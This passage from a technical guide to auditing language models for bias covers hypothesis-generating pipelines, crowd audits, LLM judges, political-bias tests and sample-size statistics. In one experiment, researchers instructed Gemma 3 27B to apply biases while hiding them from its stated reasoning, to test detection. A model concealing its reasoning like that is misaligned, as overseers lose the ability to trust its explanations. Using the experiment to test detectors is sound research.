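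An auditor can estimate the harm to a group by multiplying the feature's effect by how common the feature is in that group. For example, mistakes like these might appear in 40% of immigrants' loan applications and 10% of other people's. A penalty of 4.8 points, as in Gemma 3 27B, would then lower the approval rate by 1.9 points for immigrants and 0.5 points for everyone else, a gap of 1.4 points. Someone who knows the job or the loan then has to judge whether the feature is relevant enough to justify the gap.

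It can also be unclear which feature causes a bias. A preference for Spanish speakers might be a preference for people who know a second language, or for people who seem Hispanic. The researchers compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin in four models, using 200 pairs for each combination. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had effects close to zero in most cases. Mandarin had a large effect in one model. This suggests that ethnicity plays some part, but none of the results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The four models also didn't include QwQ-32B, the model in which the pipeline had found the Spanish effect.

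### False discoveries and missed biases

Chance probably explains very few of the 52 findings. The pipeline limits the risk of any false discovery to 5% per run, so 21 runs should produce about one false finding. A third of the paper's confidence intervals include zero, but the intervals are probably too wide because the researchers calculated them as if the two versions of each case were unrelated samples.

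The effect sizes are less certain and could easily be too high, although the paper calls them lower bounds. They average 3.4 points, but at typical sample sizes the tests reliably detect only effects of at least about 4 to 5 points. Smaller effects often pass only when random variation makes them look larger than they are, which inflates the estimates.

Edits that change more than the intended concept are a more likely source of false discoveries. The judge model removed 42% of concepts for this reason, but it can miss problems. A researcher also rated 75 pairs, and the judge's rating was within one point of the researcher's on a five-point scale for 80% of them.

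The pipeline also misses real influences. In the hiring task, it dropped age as untestable because the edits that made applicants look older also gave them more experience. Five runs on the same loan data all found gender bias in Gemma 3 12B, but only two found the preference for minority ethnicity. In another check on that model, stating a willingness to relocate raised acceptance in hiring by 2.2 to 3.1 points. This effect was larger than that of one of the gender concepts, yet the pipeline had never flagged it. A concept's absence from the results is therefore weak evidence that it has no effect.

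To test detection directly, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply biases without mentioning them in its reasoning. The pipeline caught 34 of 40. However, the researchers chose these biases from concepts the pipeline had already proposed, so the test can't measure how often o3 fails to propose a bias.

Statistical tests cannot make up for a hypothesis that was never proposed, and the model that proposes hypotheses may share the audited model's blind spots. *BiasScope* (2026) instead starts with a library of known biases in judge models, has a second model study the judge's mistakes, and adds any new biases to the library. Studying mistakes could reveal biases that nobody would guess from the inputs, but the search might stay close to the biases already in the library. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in eleven language models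 that had to discover a hidden rule about number sequences. The models often proposed examples that fitted their current guess instead of ones that could disprove it. Prompts that countered this tendency raised their success rate from 42% to 56%.

### What people add

An obvious remedy is crowd auditing, which involves people with different experiences. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined it with an automated search for new situations, with the attributes (race, gender identity and political ideology) fixed in advance. GPT-5.4 wrote everyday dilemmas based on activities in the American Time Use Survey, such as shopping or caring for a child. It then played 20 characters from each group, and each character chose between two actions.

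The search found 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In one, a person with a spreading rash could book a clinic appointment through an app or call a smaller clinic nearby. Eighteen of the 20 Asian characters chose the app, but none of the Pacific Islander or Native American characters did. Non-binary characters tended to choose privacy, and very conservative characters preferred paper to digital options. Patterns like these could matter if a personal assistant makes the same assumptions about its user, and hiring audits would not reveal them.

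These findings need more caution than the hiring results. The researchers didn't correct for running many tests, and the software could try up to three dilemmas for each of 804 combinations of activity and attribute. Even if the groups never differed, up to about 115 results could be significant by chance, so chance may explain some of the 506 but not most of them. Two other models put the groups in broadly the same order in 93% and 94% of the 306 situations tested. But those models used characters that GPT-5.4 had written, and its instructions for each character included the dilemma's central question, so the agreement may only reflect GPT-5.4's stereotypes.

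The study used human participants only after the search, when 500 US adults made 8,010 choices about which of two situations more urgently needed review. They gave priority to high-stakes decisions and to cases where every character in a group did the same thing. The size of the gap affected their choices only for political ideology. Participants also saw meaning in trivial decisions. One objected that a scenario at a fishing tournament made Native Americans seem less sociable than Hispanic people.

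However, participants who saw the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Some also accepted stereotypes they believed. In one scenario, female characters were much more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger tried the front door. One participant thought this portrayed women as fearful, while another found it realistic. Gender identity cases got the lowest priority overall, even though the model repeatedly portrayed non-binary people as all alike. A ranking by the general public can therefore give low priority to a bias against a small group, so an audit should also ask members of that group.

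The participants saw only what the software had found, so the atlas can't show what it missed. A 2023 university competition, described in *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2025), gives better evidence that people can discover biases themselves. Fifty-two students and staff submitted 75 prompts that had drawn biased answers from AI tools. The researchers reran most of them on several language models and reproduced over 80%, covering eight types of bias. One entrant asked a model whether to hire a data science student or a language model for an analysis job, and it chose the language model. The entrant called this an unjustified preference by the model for itself, a bias that a list of protected attributes would not suggest.

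Neither study compared people and software on the same task. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, where 71 people looked for many kinds of failure in AI shopping assistants, with and without AI help. The help raised the success rate of their attempts from 4.0% to 14.2% and broadened what they tried. But the AI's suggestions also steered people's later attempts, and people often accepted its assessments with little change. It therefore makes sense to collect people's own ideas before showing them a model's. Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline can test concepts that people propose alongside its own, so someone who suspects a bias doesn't have to design the experiment.

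## Scoring open-ended answers with a language model

Software can easily compare the length or sentiment of two free-text answers, but those measures don't show whether the answers differ in a way that matters. A model that suggests nursing to Mary and medicine to John might write both answers with the same length and cheerful tone. Auditors therefore often use a language model as a judge.

### How to set up a judge

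The auditor starts with a rubric, a set of instructions that defines what the judge should look for and which labels or scores it can give. Abeliuk and colleagues suggest a checklist of the information an answer to a particular task should contain. Checking whether a medical answer mentions side effects leaves less room for interpretation than judging whether the answer is good.

The judge can score each answer separately or compare two side by side. Separate scores are easy to average by group, but the Meta-Fair experiments showed that they can miss a stereotype that is only visible when the answers are compared.

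Some judges favour whichever answer comes first. The auditor runs each comparison in both orders and averages the results to cancel this out. Repeating the comparison and taking a majority vote reduces random variation. Neither step helps if the judge is consistently wrong, so people should also label a sample of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, used several of these safeguards. Claude Opus 4.5 scored pairs of answers from 0 to 3 on five kinds of bias. The researchers tested no Anthropic models, so the judge never graded answers from its own model family. They also had GLM-4.7 rescore every pair, hid the countries' names in some pairs, and had two people rate 50 pairs blind. The two judge models ranked the tested models consistently, and hiding the names changed the scores only slightly.

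### OpenAI's name-swapping study

Eloundou and colleagues give the fullest account of a language-model judge in a fairness audit. The six models they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-mini, are several generations old, so the results are out of date, but the method is still worth following.

ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. To test whether the name affected the answers, the researchers took 1.1 million real first messages from paying users, removed personal information, and generated new answers under different names. They used only first messages because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

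GPT-4o was the judge and also helped sort the messages into nine domains and 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. About 30% of messages fit one of the tasks. Sorting them can reveal a bias that affects one task but disappears in the overall average.

For each message, the judge model received two answers, without labels showing which was for a woman and which was for a man. It had to choose one of three options: giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would be. An earlier version included the labels, and the judge rated almost any difference as harmful. It often still rated the same pair as harmful after the researchers swapped the labels, which contradicted its first rating.

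The researchers then calculated a net rate:

net rate = Pr(pair fits a harmful stereotype) − Pr(pair fits it in reverse)

Suppose a model answers the ambiguous "ECE" request with education projects for 60% of women and 40% of men, and with engineering projects otherwise. For a random pair of one woman and one man, the answers fit the stereotype 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and reverse it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so the net rate is 20%. If both groups got education projects half the time, both rates would be 25% and the net rate would be zero, even though a quarter of the pairs would look sexist in isolation.

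The gender stereotype rate of under 0.1% mentioned earlier is an average over random messages. Open-ended tasks had the highest rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o mini, rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's custom instructions, so how an auditor supplies the name can affect the result. The researchers also tested four models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common afterwards.

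The net rate measures how often stereotypes occur, but not how the answers differ. To find that out, the researchers used GPT-4o in a four-step procedure they call bias enumeration:

1. **Brainstorming.** The model reads seven messages at a time, with an answer for each group, and lists differences that occur more than once.
2. **Consolidation.** It merges duplicates and turns each difference into a question, such as which response uses simpler language.
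3. **Labelling.** It answers every question for every pair, in both orders.
4. **Selection.** Software keeps the differences that are statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

The judge model then rates how harmful the remaining differences are. In GPT-4o mini's answers, the judge picked the answer given to the woman as the simpler one in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. In stories, it picked the woman's version as more likely to use female pronouns for the main character in 52.7% of pairs. Differences this small are detectable across thousands of answers, but individual users would probably never notice them.

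### Agreement with people on gender and race

To check the judge, the researchers had crowd workers rate 50 pairs of answers for gender stereotypes and had others do the same for race. They used public chats so that nobody had to read private ones. They also tried judges from other companies. The table shows how closely three judges' ratings correlated with the workers' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

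| Stereotypes about | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Asian users | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Black users | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Hispanic users | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o generally gave lower harm ratings for race than for gender, but the race results are less trustworthy because its ratings correlated more weakly with human ratings. Eloundou and colleagues conclude that judges from other model families did not agree substantially better with people. This holds for three of the four rows, but Llama's correlation for Hispanic users was twice GPT-4o's. An auditor should therefore check a judge separately for each group, because good agreement on gender may not carry over to race.

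GPT-4o and people also agreed only weakly on some of the differences that bias enumeration found. For simpler language, the correlation was only 0.48. In one case, a user asked for help with the grammar of "I are to finish this". GPT-4o rated one answer as certain to use simpler language, while people tended to choose the other.

The strong result for gender comes from 50 pairs that the researchers chose to cover the full range of the judge's ratings, so clear stereotypes were far more common in the sample than in ordinary chats. This tends to raise the correlation. The result also doesn't show how often the judge would flag a harmless pair in ordinary chats, where almost all pairs are harmless.

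### What a judge's mistakes do to the result

False alarms matter most when bias is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are biased, and a language model judge catches 90% of the biased answers but also flags 2% of the unbiased ones. It would flag 90 biased answers and 198 unbiased ones, so about 69% of its flags would be false alarms.

| | Biased | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
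| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |

The judge reports a rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and about two in three flags are false. If s is the share of biased answers the judge catches, f the share of clean answers it flags, and π the true rate, then the reported rate r is

r = sπ + f(1 − π)

An auditor who knows s and f can recover the true rate as π = (r − f)/(s − f), which here gives 1%. But the result is sensitive to f. If the auditor assumed the judge flagged 1% of clean answers instead of 2%, the corrected rate would be 2.1%. Estimating f precisely enough takes a lot of human labelling. If people checked 200 clean answers and found four false flags, f could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%.

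Comparing two groups is easier, provided the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for both. The false flags then cancel:

r₂ − r₁ = (s − f)(π₂ − π₁)

If the true rates are 1% and 3%, the same judge reports 2.9% and 4.6%. The gap shrinks slightly, from 2 points to 1.8, but the judge would report no gap if the true rates were equal. The ratio between the two groups' rates shrinks much more, from 3 to 1.6.

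Subtracting one group's reported rate from the other's is unreliable when the judge's error rates differ between groups. Suppose both groups have a true rate of 1%, but the judge flags 2% of clean answers for one group and 4% for the other, perhaps because it reacts to any mention of ethnicity. It then reports 2.9% and 4.9%, a 2-point gap that does not exist. Unequal errors can also hide a real gap. If the true rates are 1% and 2%, but the judge catches 90% of the first group's cases and only 45% of the second's, it reports 2.9% for both.

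If the name has no effect on the answers, a false flag is equally likely to go in either direction, because the judge isn't told who got which answer. The expected value of OpenAI's net rate is therefore zero, however inaccurate the judge is. But if the name changes the answers in a harmless way and the judge misclassifies the change as a harmful stereotype, the errors will mostly go in the same direction and remain after subtraction. Restaurant recommendation was one of the tasks with relatively high racial ratings. A model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian name, and whether that is harmful is a debatable question that subtracting rates can't answer.

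### How consistent judges are

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two answers on 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same task. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favored the answer shown first on 72% of tasks. The two judges agreed on 76% of tasks (a kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

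It took a majority of 11 votes to match the long-run verdict about 95% of the time, because a few tasks caused most of the inconsistency. Three votes would have been enough if every task had the same 13.6% rate of dissenting verdicts. On about a third of the tasks, each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times, so it makes sense to run a few votes on every task and add more where the votes split.

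The study used small, older judges and chose answers of similar quality, so it probably overstates how often a current judge would change its verdict on an obvious case. But *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 judges on 650 questions and found the same problem in stronger models. Even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Having the judge write a rubric before comparing answers reduced inconsistency between the two answer orders by 16%, and panels of several models improved results by up to 15%. People were also inconsistent, in about a third of comparisons on complex tasks.

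Both studies measured general answer quality. Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) looked specifically at bias in *DyMT-ESB*. They had GPT-4o-mini label chatbot replies as biased or not, and three people labelled 125 of the same replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the people scored 0.76 with one another and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.70 with their majority verdict. This is encouraging, but a majority verdict should be easier to match than one person's opinion, since individual mistakes partly cancel out. The three people also co-wrote the paper and worked from shared guidelines, so members of the public would probably agree less.

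The same study found that bias sometimes first appeared several turns into a conversation. A test like OpenAI's, which covers only the first answer, would miss those cases.

People sometimes disagree because they have different views of what bias is, as participants in the crowd audit did about the siren scenario. A judge's rating of such a case isn't simply right or wrong, so an auditor should report how people's ratings split and compare the judge with raters from the affected group as well as with the overall average. Eloundou and colleagues did some of this by recruiting equal numbers of raters from both groups in each racial comparison. They also found that men and women rated gender stereotypes similarly.

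High agreement between judges can also be misleading, because they may share a bias that adding more judges won't remove. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored political leanings with three judges, from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose kappa was 0.84 to 0.91. The researchers then gave them a clearly left-leaning answer, a clearly right-leaning one and a balanced one. The judges told the three apart, but they did not score the balanced answer as exactly neutral, and they penalised the right-leaning one strongly.

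### Testing political even-handedness

Political audits compare viewpoints instead of demographic groups. They became more urgent for US companies in July 2025, with an executive order meant to keep "woke" AI out of government. It was unclear how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic published automated tests that autumn, and Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's test to the administration's campaign.

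Earlier tests often used the Political Compass, a multiple-choice questionnaire that places people on a left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian one. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) ran it on eight models in 300 configurations. Most models scored as left-libertarian on average, but their scores depended heavily on the language, the wording of the instructions and the answer format.

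OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with more realistic questions. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each written from five perspectives, from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 thinking, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
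- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another without being asked to
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero, so part of every score may reflect the strictness of the rubric.

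Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines bias and instead targets certain behaviours. The five categories amount to a working definition, but his objection has some merit, because a model that amplified every user's politics equally would score badly for flattery without leaning left or right. The Decoder notes that the framework reflects OpenAI's own definitions and that the company developed it mainly for US English. OpenAI's early checks found similar kinds of bias in other regions.

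OpenAI also ran the judge on real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. By the arithmetic above, a rate this low requires the judge to flag fewer than about one in 10,000 clean answers. That is plausible for coding answers, which give the judge little to flag. But including nonpolitical requests also lowers the overall rate. If 1% of requests were political, 0.01% of all answers would equal 1% of the political ones. OpenAI doesn't give the judge's error rates or the score at which an answer counts as biased, so outsiders can't tell how many cases the judge missed.

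Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as one essay for a policy and one against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

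Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system prompt, the standing instructions a model is given before a chat. Claude's prompt included an instruction to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. The judge came from the company that trained two of the models being tested, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample as a check. The two judges agreed on 92% of pairs. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time.

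Chance could account for much of the 92% agreement. If two judges each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree on 82%, so 92% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.56. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains some of the disagreement. The largest gap between the judges was for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was neutral but avoided the request, or in which one side got a noticeably more persuasive case, while Claude failed such pairs. Different judges can therefore apply the same rubric differently.

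Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports newer results on the same 1,350 pairs. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% and its predecessor 94.9%. The improvement came mainly from humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. The remaining 1.7% is about 23 pairs. Two Claude judges disagreed on a larger share of pairs, 6%, in 2025, so this test may no longer distinguish the best models.

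An even-handedness score also doesn't show which side got the worse answer. *Clash of Languages* (2026) adapts Anthropic's rubric to measure this by subtracting the amount of refusal and hedging on the "pro" side of an issue from the amount on the "con" side. Equal treatment can be a mistake when the evidence clearly favours one side. Anthropic wants Claude to be factually accurate as well as balanced, but the three scores mostly measure balance. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition and that other measures could give quite different results.

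Two other approaches rely less on a judge's idea of balance. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) has models predict votes on parliamentary motions and compares the predictions with how real parties voted. This shows which parties a model is closest to, but it doesn't test how the model answers ordinary questions. Andrew Hall and two coauthors measured what users perceive. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Perceptions matter for trust, but users can mistake an accurate answer for a biased one.

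### When a judge is worth using

The best argument for using a language model as a judge is that it can score many more answers than people can. In the study by Feng and colleagues, people took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare two answers, even when the answers differed widely in quality. At that speed, one person would need about six years of full-time work to make 100,000 comparisons. OpenAI could not have broken its results down into 66 tasks without a language model judge.

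Judges also help protect privacy. Eloundou and colleagues could study real conversations without having people read them, because the judge produced only totals and short, generic descriptions, which the researchers reviewed before publication. The alternative is often to test invented prompts, which may not resemble what people ask. But keeping the conversations private prevents outsiders from checking the work. The human ratings came from public chats, and the judge may be less accurate on private ones.

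The most serious objection is that a judge can miss biases that people would notice, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. This is more likely if the judge shares the audited model's blind spots. An audit that reports only what the judge flagged will not reveal the biases it missed.

People can correct for some of this by reading every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. In the example with 10,000 answers, they would read 288 flagged answers and reject the 198 false alarms. The judge missed only 10 biased answers, so a sample of 1,000 unflagged answers would probably contain about one, too few to estimate the number missed precisely. But if the judge had caught only half of the biased answers, the sample would contain about five, a good reason to rewrite the rubric or try another judge.

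## Deciding how many queries to send and which ones

A sample too small to show what a judge missed can also be too small to show a gap between groups. The number of cases an auditor needs depends mostly on the smallest gap worth detecting, so it's best to choose that gap before sending any queries.

### Sample size for a given gap

For two separate groups with selection rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

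n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

Here z_α is 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. The other constant, z_β, is 0.84 for 80% power, which means the test detects a gap of the chosen size 80% of the time. To detect a difference between 51% and 49%, an auditor needs

n = 2.80² × 0.4998/0.02² ≈ 9,800 cases per group.

Detecting a gap between two groups' selection rates takes the most data when the rates are near 50%. A 2-point gap takes about 9,800 cases per group to detect at that level, compared with about 3,500 when the rates are around 10%. Comparing true positive rates takes more data, because only qualified people count. If 40% of applicants are qualified, the auditor needs 24,500 applicants per group to get 9,800 qualified ones. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas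 for both kinds of comparison and advises treating the results as rough approximations.

Paired tests need far fewer cases. If d is the share of pairs that disagree and g is the gap, the number of pairs is roughly

n = (z_α + z_β)² × d/g²

With the 5.8% disagreement rate of GPT-3.5-turbo in the hiring study, a 2-point gap takes about 1,140 pairs.

| Smallest gap to detect | Cases per group, unpaired | Pairs, if 5.8% disagree |
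|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 4,550 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 1,140 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 180 |

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of pairs needed. The number also depends on the disagreement rate, d, which ranged from 2.3% for Gemma-4-31B to 15.2% for Llama-3.1-8B across the fourteen models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. Detecting a 2-point gap would take about 450 pairs at the lower rate and about 3,000 at the higher. A pilot run of a few hundred pairs gives a usable estimate of d.

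### What "no significant difference" means

Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 51% for men and 49% for women, and an auditor tests 500 of each. The audit has only about a 10% chance of detecting the gap, so it will most likely report no significant difference. That result is weak evidence of fairness because the audit would probably have produced it with or without the gap.

An interval is more informative. The 95% confidence interval for a gap between separate groups is

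(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

If the small audit observes rates of 50% and 49%, the interval runs from −5.2 to 7.2 points. The same rates with 9,800 people per group give an interval of −0.4 to 2.4 points. Neither gap is statistically significant, but an employer that tolerates gaps of up to 5 points can accept only the second result, because the first interval includes a 7-point gap. A null result from a large audit can be strong evidence that any gap is small. For GPT-5.4-mini, the interval for the racial gap in hiring was −0.48 to 0.21 points, so an average gap of one point is unlikely on that task.

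An audit's decision rule also determines who benefits from an inconclusive result. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) suggest that a regulator could require the whole interval to lie beyond the legal limit before finding a violation. This protects companies from false accusations, but it also rewards them for keeping their audits small. A rule that passes a tool only if the whole interval falls within the tolerance has the opposite effect.

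Some groups are too small for any gap to be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calls this the "no-power" zone. A tool that selects 10% of applicants would reject all 28 members of a group by chance about 5% of the time. Even if the tool rejected everyone in a group, the group would need slightly more than 28 members for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. The choice of test can also matter. In simulations in *FairTree* (2026), one test almost never detected moderate gaps in a model's errors between two groups, while another had a reasonable chance of detecting them in the same data.

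### How intersectional groups multiply

Five attributes with four values each make 4⁵ = 1,024 intersectional groups. Auditing all of them with 9,800 cases per group would take about 10 million cases. An auditor with 10,000 cases would have about ten per group.

A common compromise is to test attributes two at a time. Five attributes make ten pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are 160 groups to test. If 10,000 cases are spread evenly across the 16 combinations for each pair, each group has 625 cases. This is enough to find a large disparity, but the auditor won't see a problem that affects only people with three particular attributes.

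Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If no group differed from the rest, 1,024 tests at the 5% level would still flag about 51 groups. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but each group needs about three times as many cases to keep the same statistical power.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged results that are false alarms. The auditor sorts the m results by p-value, smallest first. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if chance alone were at work. The result ranked k has a threshold of 0.05 × k/m. The auditor finds the last result that falls below its threshold, then flags it and every result before it.

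The racial gaps for the fourteen hiring models make a convenient example:

| Rank | Model | p-value | Threshold | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Eight models | Below 0.001 | 0.0036 to 0.0286 | Yes |
| 9 | Grok-4.1-fast | 0.019 | 0.0321 | Yes |
| 10 | Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.041 | 0.0357 | No |
| 11 to 14 | Four models | Above 0.05 | 0.0393 to 0.05 | No |

Without a correction, ten gaps are significant. Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.0036 and keeps eight, while Benjamini-Hochberg keeps nine. Benjamini-Hochberg suits an audit that screens many groups and then investigates the flagged ones, since a few false alarms do little harm at that stage. Bonferroni is safer if a single flag would lead to a public accusation. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) notes that Benjamini-Hochberg requires certain conditions on how the tests are related. Auditors need to check these conditions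 in an intersectional audit because the groups overlap, so the same person can count towards the results for older women, Black women and older Black people.

### What single-attribute audits miss

An intersectional group can do badly because separate disadvantages add up or because the combination has an effect of its own, called an interaction. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows that auditors often confuse the two. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety than the reference group, and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the effects just add, a Muslim woman is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference group. A common rule flags this as intersectional bias because 5 is more than either 3 or 4, even though there is no interaction.

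To measure how often this happens, the researchers built datasets in which attributes had separate effects but never interacted. The common rule, with its usual significance test, wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 groups per dataset. Their own method fits a model that simply adds up the separate effects of each attribute, and measures how far each group's average lies from the model's prediction. To see how large a distance chance can produce, it simulates 2,000 datasets by keeping the predictions and randomly flipping the signs of the differences between the data and the predictions. It flags a group only if its distance, adjusted for group size, is greater than the largest such distance in 95% of the simulated datasets.

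This reduced the false flags to 0.09 per dataset. The method also found 84% of the interactions that the researchers planted, compared with 32% for the common rule with a repaired significance test. It is less reliable for answers on a four-point or five-point scale, where rounding can create small interactions. It raised at least one false flag in 20% of such datasets, above the 5% target.

Rahul and colleagues then had 13 open models rate 10,000 fictional Indian people on personality and mental health. On average, the method flagged 22 of the 738 groups, or 3.0%. A third of the flags involved combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation. Even with 10,000 people, 47 combinations of caste and class had too few members to test. A separate paired test found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models.

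An audit that tests one attribute at a time would miss these interactions. But a group can still be badly treated without an interaction. The Muslim woman in the example faces both biases in full, and a single-attribute audit would report neither her combined disadvantage nor how many people share it. It therefore makes sense to report each group's total gap, which shows who is worst off, along with any interaction, which helps explain why.

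Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, added other attributes to existing test questions about one attribute, without changing the correct answer. One question describes a woman who is good at science and a man who is struggling in maths, and asks who wants to major in a STEM subject. A model that correctly chose the woman switched to the man when the text called both people Asian. The benchmark, ComFair, contains 479,066 such variations.

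Average scores hide many of these changes. In one task, models judged whether a text about gender contained bias. When the researchers added the word "Black", GPT-5-mini got 17% of its previously correct answers wrong and 52% of its previously wrong answers right. The rankings of the ten models often changed too, so a company looking for the fairest model might choose a different one if it tested two attributes together instead of one.

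Inserting any word can change a model's answer, so the researchers also tried "standing" as a placebo in a different task. Across five models, "Black" raised the average F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) by 0.10, while "standing" lowered it by 0.01. The meaning of "Black" evidently mattered, although two models barely reacted to the word. The placebo test covered only average scores, so some individual answers may still have changed because of ordinary inconsistency.

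### Repeated runs

Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, measured that inconsistency directly. They asked six models 448 multiple-choice questions about people who differed in race and either gender or social status, 20 times each. On average, Llama-3 gave its most common answer to a question in 73% of runs, and Gemma-3 in 99.65%. Consistent answers can still be wrong, though. Gemma-3 did much better on some questions than on others, so it was probably making the same mistakes every time.

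In 112 of the questions, the text gave too little information to tell who had done something wrong, so the correct answer was "unknown". Llama-3 chose the stereotyped person at least once on all 112, Gemini-2.5-Flash on 12 and Claude Sonnet 4 on none. Counting a question if the stereotype appears even once makes rare errors look common. A model that gave a stereotyped answer 5% of the time would do so at least once in 20 runs on about 64% of questions. Also reporting the share of all runs that gave a stereotyped answer would avoid this.

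Repeated runs don't replace new cases. Running 50 résumés 200 times each gives a precise result for those 50, but little information about other applicants' résumés. For a fixed budget, testing more résumés once or twice each will usually give a better estimate of the average gap.

The study also shows that subgroup metrics can mislead when groups are small. One metric multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the sample. It was close to zero for every model, but it would rise by only 0.02 if a group making up 4% of the sample got favourable answers 50 percentage points less often than average. Another metric uses the ratio between two groups' rates, which becomes infinite if one group has no favourable answers. This happened in eight of the twelve combinations of model and dataset when the questions lacked information, because most models nearly always answered "unknown". Plain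 rates with intervals are easier to interpret than either metric.

### Choosing the most informative queries

An auditor can also save queries by choosing them as the audit goes along, which is called active sampling. Hartmann and colleagues' Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA) uses active sampling to estimate differences in AUC. For a model that scores comments for toxicity, AUC is the chance that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The audit compares the AUC for comments about two groups, such as Black and white people.

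BAFA uses two surrogates, which are small language models that stand in for the audited one:

1. Query the audited model on a small sample that covers both groups, with toxic and harmless comments about each.
2. Train both surrogates to match the scores received so far within a set tolerance. One makes the disparity over the whole dataset as large as possible, and the other makes it as small as possible.
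3. Take the two disparities as the ends of an interval. If half its width is within the target error, stop and report the midpoint.
4. Otherwise, query the comments on which the surrogates differ most and return to step 2.

If the surrogates give disparities of 0.18 and 0.10, for example, the estimate is 0.14, plus or minus 0.04. If they score one comment 0.9 and 0.2, the audited model's score can't be close to both, so querying the model on that comment will rule out at least one surrogate and usually narrow the interval.

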